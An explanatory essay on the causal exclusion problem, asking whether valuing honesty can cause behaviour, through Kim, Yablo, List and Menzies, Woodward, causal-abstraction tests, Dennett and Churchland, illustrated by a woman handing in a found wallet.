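Experiments that try to change people's values assume that values can cause behaviour. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed an argument that seems to rule this out without any experiment. Suppose Ruth finds a wallet containing £60 at the lunch stall and hands it in because she values honesty. Her arm moves because nerve signals make her muscles contract, and those signals come from earlier brain activity. If that activity is enough to move her arm, it is hard to see how her valuing honesty could also be a cause.

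### The exclusion argument

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* presents the argument as a set of principles that are plausible separately but seem to conflict. Applied to Ruth, they come to this:

1. Ruth's valuing honesty caused her to hand in the wallet.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, so some activity in Ruth's neurons was enough to make her hand it in.
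3. Valuing honesty isn't the same thing as that neural activity.
4. An event with one sufficient cause can't have another cause at the same time, unless the event is overdetermined, as when lightning strikes a house just as somebody drops a lit match in it.
5. Ruth's action wasn't overdetermined, because her valuing honesty depends on her neurons and isn't a second, independent process.

If the last four are true, the first is false.

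The first premise is supported by an argument as well as by common sense. Ruth may also have hoped for a reward, and we can ask whether she acted on that hope or on her honesty. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the difference between having a reason and acting on it makes sense only if reasons are causes. Conservation laws in physics support the second premise, as does neuroscientists' success in tracing behaviour to the brain. The usual argument for the third is that different physical states can underlie the same mental state. Ruth, for example, already valued honesty when she was twelve, and her brain has changed a lot since then.

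Kim favoured giving up the third premise and identifying mental causes with physical ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* describes one way to do this, which is to say that there is no general property of pain, only pain-in-humans, pain-in-octopuses and so on. This works less well for honesty. If Ruth and her friend Asha value honesty through different neural arrangements, valuing honesty would be a different property in each of them, and perhaps another in Ruth at twelve, so a psychologist who compared them would have no shared property to study.

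The argument also applies to any property that different physical arrangements can produce, which includes most of what biologists and geologists study. Some philosophers take this as evidence that the argument is wrong, while others think it shows how much those sciences leave unexplained. Kim tried to limit the argument's scope by pointing out that a ten-kilogram table can do things that none of its particles can, so wholes have causal powers of their own. He thought the argument still applied to valuing honesty, because the value and the neural activity belong to the same brain. But it would then apply to a nerve impulse too, since many arrangements of charged particles within one neuron could produce it. If Kim's argument rules out Ruth's honesty as a cause, it probably also rules out her neurons' impulses and Worley's neuron-level gears.

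### As specific as the effect requires

Stephen Yablo's 1992 reply begins with a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things. It sees a crimson card and pecks. The card's crimson colour was sufficient for the peck, so by Kim's principle the card's redness did nothing. But the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet card, and citing crimson as the cause wrongly suggests that it wouldn't. Yablo proposed that a cause should be proportional to its effect, specific enough to bring it about but no more specific than that.

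The exact firing of Ruth's neurons looks like the crimson. If one cell had fired a millisecond later, the pattern would have been different and she would still have handed in the wallet. Yablo thought that a mental state is related to a neural one much as red is related to crimson, which other philosophers dispute. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, keep his idea of proportionality without relying on that comparison. On their account, F causes G if F makes a difference to G, which takes two conditions:

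- In relevantly similar situations where F is present, G is present.
- In relevantly similar situations where F is absent, G is absent.

Suppose a drug cures an illness at any dose of 150 mg or more, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150 mg. "She took more than 50 mg" fails the first condition, because 100 mg wouldn't have cured her. "She took exactly 150 mg" fails the second, because 200 mg would have cured her too. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference.

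List and Menzies apply this to recordings of monkeys' brain activity made by Richard Andersen's group. A computer program used the firing rates of cells in a region that helps to plan reaching to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy. Many different sequences of impulses give the same average rate, so many exact patterns can realise one intention. If the pattern on a given trial had been slightly different, the monkey would probably still have had the same intention and made the same reach. The intention therefore meets both conditions, but the exact pattern fails the second.

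The right cause to cite, then, may be the value or the neural pattern, depending on the case. Suppose that Ruth would have kept the wallet if she hadn't valued honesty, and that changing her firing pattern would depart less from what happened than removing the value would.

| If Ruth still valued honesty but her neurons fired in a different pattern | Could the pattern easily have been different? | What caused her to hand in the wallet |
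|---|---|---|
| She would still hand it in | Either way | Her valuing honesty, but not the exact pattern |
| She would keep it | Yes | The exact pattern, but not her valuing honesty |
| She would keep it | No | Both |

In the first row, the value excludes the neural pattern as a cause, which is the reverse of what Kim's argument leads people to expect. List and Menzies call the link between value and action in this case realisation-insensitive. The third row shows that a version of the exclusion principle about difference-makers isn't true in general. Which row Ruth belongs in depends on facts about her brain, so nobody can work it out just by thinking about the concept of a cause.

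Kim's answer is that he means causation in a stronger sense, in which a cause generates or produces its effect. List and Menzies object that nobody has explained this stronger sense. If it only means that the cause guarantees the effect, then a man who takes a contraceptive pill produces his own failure to get pregnant. Kim might still be right that only physical events produce anything, but a theory of values needs a causal model that predicts what would happen if something were changed, and the two conditions cover that.

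List and Menzies's account has a different weakness, because it depends on which situations count as relevantly similar. In *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, Jäger raises two objections to their account, offers an improved version of Yablo's theory instead, and doubts that they have refuted the exclusion principle for difference-makers.

The result about the monkeys also shows less about neurons than it seems to, because List and Menzies compare the intention with one exact pattern of impulses, while Andersen's program used average firing rates. "The average rate was high" could meet both conditions just as well as "the monkey intended to reach left", and it still describes neurons. So even when the value is a better cause to cite than the exact pattern, a coarser neural variable may be as good as the value, which is roughly what Worley was hoping to find.

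### Changing the value changes the neurons

On Woodward's interventionist account, we test whether Ruth's honesty caused what she did by changing how much she values honesty while holding fixed anything else that could affect the outcome. Critics have turned this requirement into a new exclusion argument. If "anything else" includes her neurons, nobody can meet the requirement, because her values can't change while every neuron stays as it was. Her honesty would then not count as a cause of anything. In *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) develop what they consider the strongest form of this argument and a possible way to avoid its conclusion.

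Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, rejects the requirement. An intervention on Ruth's honesty also changes the neural activity that realises it, just as nobody can heat a gas without changing how its molecules move. This seems right, because experimenters hold other things fixed to rule out separate routes to the effect, such as the good mood that a programme about kindness might also produce in students. The neural activity realises Ruth's honesty on that occasion, so it isn't a separate route.

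But if the neurons can vary, different neural states can realise the same value, and those states might have different effects. Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, therefore adds a condition he calls conditional independence. A high-level variable counts as a cause only if nearly all the ways of realising its value lead to the same result, or to the same probability of that result. For example, many arrangements of molecules give a gas the same temperature, but once we know the temperature, further details about the molecules make almost no difference to the pressure.

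*Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* uses the example of total cholesterol, which shows what goes wrong when the condition fails. The total includes LDL ("bad" cholesterol) and HDL ("good" cholesterol). Two diets could raise the total by the same amount, one through LDL and the other through HDL, and affect the heart differently, so there is no single answer to what happens if we raise total cholesterol.

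Woodward agrees with List and Menzies about a lot, but he treats proportionality differently. *Explanatory Autonomy* (Woodward 2018) treats it as one respect in which true causal claims can be more or less useful for explanation. On this view, the card's being crimson did cause the peck, but "it was red" is the better explanation. That is easier to accept than the claim that Ruth's exact neural activity had no causal role. A surgeon who wanted to know why her hand jerked halfway to the counter might need those details.

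### The two-neuron test

Researchers who study causal models have turned the idea of fitting a high-level description to a low-level system into a mathematical test. Rubenstein and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, start with two models of the same system. A translation τ turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the high-level one, and a second translation ω does the same for interventions. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every intervention i that the modeller wants to consider,

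τ(result of i in the detailed model) = result of ω(i) in the high-level model

Intervening on the neurons and then translating the result into high-level terms must give the same answer as translating the intervention first and then using the high-level model. If chance is involved, the two answers must match as probability distributions.

Suppose, very unrealistically, that how much Ruth values honesty depends on two neurons, which fire x₁ and x₂ times when she sees the wallet. Each can fire 0, 1 or 2 times. A psychologist adds x₁ and x₂, calls the total V, and proposes a high-level model in which V is how much honesty matters to Ruth at that moment and she hands in the wallet if V is at least 3. The next table compares two brains she might have. In the first, the neurons have equal influence on what she does, and in the second, the first neuron has twice as much influence as the other.

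| x₁ | x₂ | V | Hands it in when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3 | Hands it in when 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | No | No |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | No | No |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | No | No |

In the first brain, an experimenter can make the neurons fire (2,1) or (1,2), and Ruth hands in the wallet either way. Both interventions translate to "set V to 3", and the high-level model predicts that she will hand it in. The model's prediction matches what Ruth does here and for every other state, so V is a sound causal variable. Someone who only wants to know what Ruth will do doesn't need to look at the neurons separately.

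With the second brain, (2,1) gives a weighted total of 5 and Ruth hands in the wallet, but (1,2) gives only 4 and she keeps it. The high-level model makes just one prediction for "set V to 3", so it must be wrong about one of these states. Here V is a summary of her neurons that happens to predict her behaviour. If the two states are equally common, Ruth always keeps the wallet when V is below 3, hands it in half the time when V is 3, and always hands it in when V is 4, so an observer would find a strong correlation. But if an experimenter raised V from 2 to 3, the result would depend on which neuron changed. Changing the firing from (1,1) to (1,2) would have no effect, while changing it to (2,1) would make her hand in the wallet.

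V is still a useful summary, because it determines what the second Ruth will do at every value except 3. *Autonomy generalised* describes this sort of partial independence, in which some low-level details matter and others don't once the high-level facts are known. If the psychologist replaced V with 2x₁ + x₂, the new variable would pass the test completely. V fails because she gave the neurons the wrong weights, and a revised measure of honesty might work.

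In the 2017 version of the test, the modeller decides which interventions to consider. A psychologist who left (1,2) off the list could make V pass the test for either brain. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) closes this loophole with a series of increasingly strict definitions. In the stricter ones, the translation of states determines how interventions translate, and the strictest also requires the high-level model to be correct for every intervention that can be described in its terms. The paper also rules out models that match only because someone chose convenient probabilities for the background conditions.

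### Translations that fit anything

Even the stricter test can be too easy to pass. For the second brain, we could define a variable H, called "honesty", that is 1 in the states (2,1) and (2,2) and 0 in all the others. H predicts the result of every intervention on the two neurons, but only because we defined it by looking up what Ruth would do. We could define a thermostat's "compassion" in the same way, as 1 in exactly those states in which it turns the heating on.

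Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, makes a related objection to interventionist accounts of explanation. She argues that their criteria for choosing variables favour explanations that are either too detailed or so general that they are nearly vacuous. For example, "Ruth was in some state that would make her hand in the wallet" explains almost nothing, even though it is perfectly proportional to what she did.

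Researchers who study how artificial neural networks reach their answers have met the same problem. They often test whether a network follows some algorithm by looking for a translation from the network's internal activity to the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the translation can be. Without such a limit, a successful match is no evidence about what the network is doing.

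Most such studies allow only linear translations, which are weighted sums like V and 2x₁ + x₂. That would exclude most lookup tables. But Sutter and colleagues point out that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't include this restriction, and that without it there is no principled way to trade off a translation's simplicity against its fit. Rubenstein and colleagues had also left open how to choose among the exact transformations of a model. The restriction is an assumption about how networks store information, and we would need separate evidence that brains store it the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem similarly implies that inferring values from behaviour requires assumptions that the behaviour itself can't supply.

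Another way to restrict the translation is to require one variable to account for several acts. If Ruth values honesty, that should also affect whether she speaks up when the stallholder gives her too much change. Suppose that here the second neuron counts double, so she speaks up when x₁ + 2x₂ is at least 5. Then in the state (2,1) she hands in the wallet but keeps the extra change, and in (1,2) she does the opposite. No single scale of honesty with one cut-off for each act fits both results, because (2,1) would have to be above (1,2) on that scale for the wallet and below it for the change. We could still write a separate lookup table for each act, but then we would have two variables and no reason to call both honesty. This restriction is less arbitrary than linearity, because people use the word "honest" to connect what somebody does in different situations.

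### If nothing in the brain corresponds to honesty

If Ruth's values depend entirely on her brain, some translation from her neurons to "values honesty" must exist, even if it is only an endless list of brain states. The interesting question is therefore whether any reasonably simple neural variable corresponds to honesty and also predicts what would happen under intervention. Part of the difficulty in finding one could lie outside her head. Many philosophers think that what a thought is about depends on the thinker's surroundings and history as well as her brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with a vending machine, which responds to a coin's size and weight. A coin is a real quarter because of where it was made, but the machine would also accept a good counterfeit. Similarly, Ruth's thought about the wallet's owner depends on there being an owner, while her neurons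 respond only to the signals that reach them.

Daniel Dennett is the least troubled by this possibility. In his intentional stance, we assume that Ruth is rational, attribute beliefs and desires to her on that basis, and use them to predict what she will do. According to Turner's *A Principle of Intentionality* (2017), Dennett admits that this looks circular but thinks that the independently testable predictions it produces rescue it. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett proposed a standard for when such a description picks out something real. A pattern is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing them item by item.

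Suppose Ruth has a hundred chances to deceive somebody and tells the truth on 92 of them. Recording each choice separately takes 100 bits. "She tells the truth, except on these eight occasions" takes about 37 bits plus the length of the rule, because there are about 186 billion ways to choose eight occasions out of a hundred. If she had told the truth on 50 occasions at random, the rule would save nothing. By Dennett's standard, Ruth's honesty is a real pattern, whatever a brain scan shows. Somebody else might describe her as loyal, with a different list of exceptions and about the same saving, and Dennett accepts that there may be no further fact about which description is right.

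If honesty only compresses behaviour, it is real as a descriptive model but not as a cause. V, for example, compresses the behaviour of the second two-neuron brain quite well but doesn't cause it. But intervening on a pattern can also change what happens next. Dennett's favourite example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule about their neighbours. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. No cell moves and the glider has no permanent parts, yet if we erase it, whatever it was about to hit survives. If Ruth's honesty is like a glider, it can be a cause even though no particular neurons are responsible for it from one year to the next. This is compatible with Charlie Steiner's view that preferences belong to the description of a person, which doesn't imply that preferences have no effects.

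In 1981, Paul Churchland drew the much harsher conclusion that everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a theory of how people work, and probably a false one. It explains very little about sleep, memory, learning or mental illness, has barely changed since the ancient Greeks, and doesn't connect well with biology. Chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston, but they stopped believing in it because nothing in the new chemistry did what phlogiston was supposed to do. Churchland expected that scientists might abandon beliefs and desires for the same reason. If he is right and no neural variable corresponds to honesty, then nobody values honesty, including Ruth. A helper that tried to serve her values would be trying to serve something that doesn't exist.

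This goes well beyond what a failed search for a neural variable would justify. Everyday concepts let us predict a great deal, such as that Ruth will come to lunch on Thursday because she told Asha she would. Phlogiston had no comparable record once chemists had a rival theory. Churchland's complaints about sleep and memory are also less damaging if people never used these concepts to explain sleep. He also recognised a range of outcomes between keeping an old concept intact and discarding it, and replacing V with 2x₁ + x₂ would fall somewhere in the middle. Scientists did something similar with heat when they gave up the idea of a heat fluid but kept temperature, which turned out to be a good summary of how molecules move.

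To conclude that nothing in the brain corresponds to honesty, researchers first need to know how to look for it. Jolien Francken, Marc Slors and Carl Craver (2022) identify three problems for neuroscientists who try to match mental capacities with neural mechanisms. One is deciding which tasks use the same capacity. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal, and found that a child's honesty on one test only weakly predicted honesty on another, with an average correlation of about 0.2. The tests may have measured honesty badly, or there may be no single thing for them all to measure.

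The second problem is which differences between mechanisms to ignore. Joshua Greene and Joseph Paxton (2009) paid people in a scanner for correctly predicting coin tosses, and sometimes let them report for themselves whether they had been right. People whose scores suggested that they were honest showed no extra activity in regions linked to self-control when they passed up the chance to cheat. People who seemed to have cheated at other times did, even when they admitted to a wrong guess. These are two ways of being honest if self-control counts as a detail, and two different capacities if it doesn't. The third problem is what to count as part of the mechanism. Ruth couldn't have handed in the wallet without seeing it, but few people would include her eyesight in her honesty.

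Francken, Slors and Craver argue that these problems depend on one another. Researchers often decide whether two tasks involve the same capacity by checking whether they engage the same mechanism, but they can't tell whether the mechanisms are the same until they know which details matter for the capacity. Suppose researchers scanned people during a wallet test and a change test and found nothing in common. The problem could be the tasks, the level of detail at which they compared the mechanisms, or where they drew the mechanisms' boundaries, and they would have to adjust all three together. If the tests still had nothing in common, and results on one predicted results on the other no better than before, psychologists would have a reason to divide "honesty" into narrower concepts, such as not taking what belongs to others and not leaving people with false beliefs, and to look for a neural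 variable behind each.
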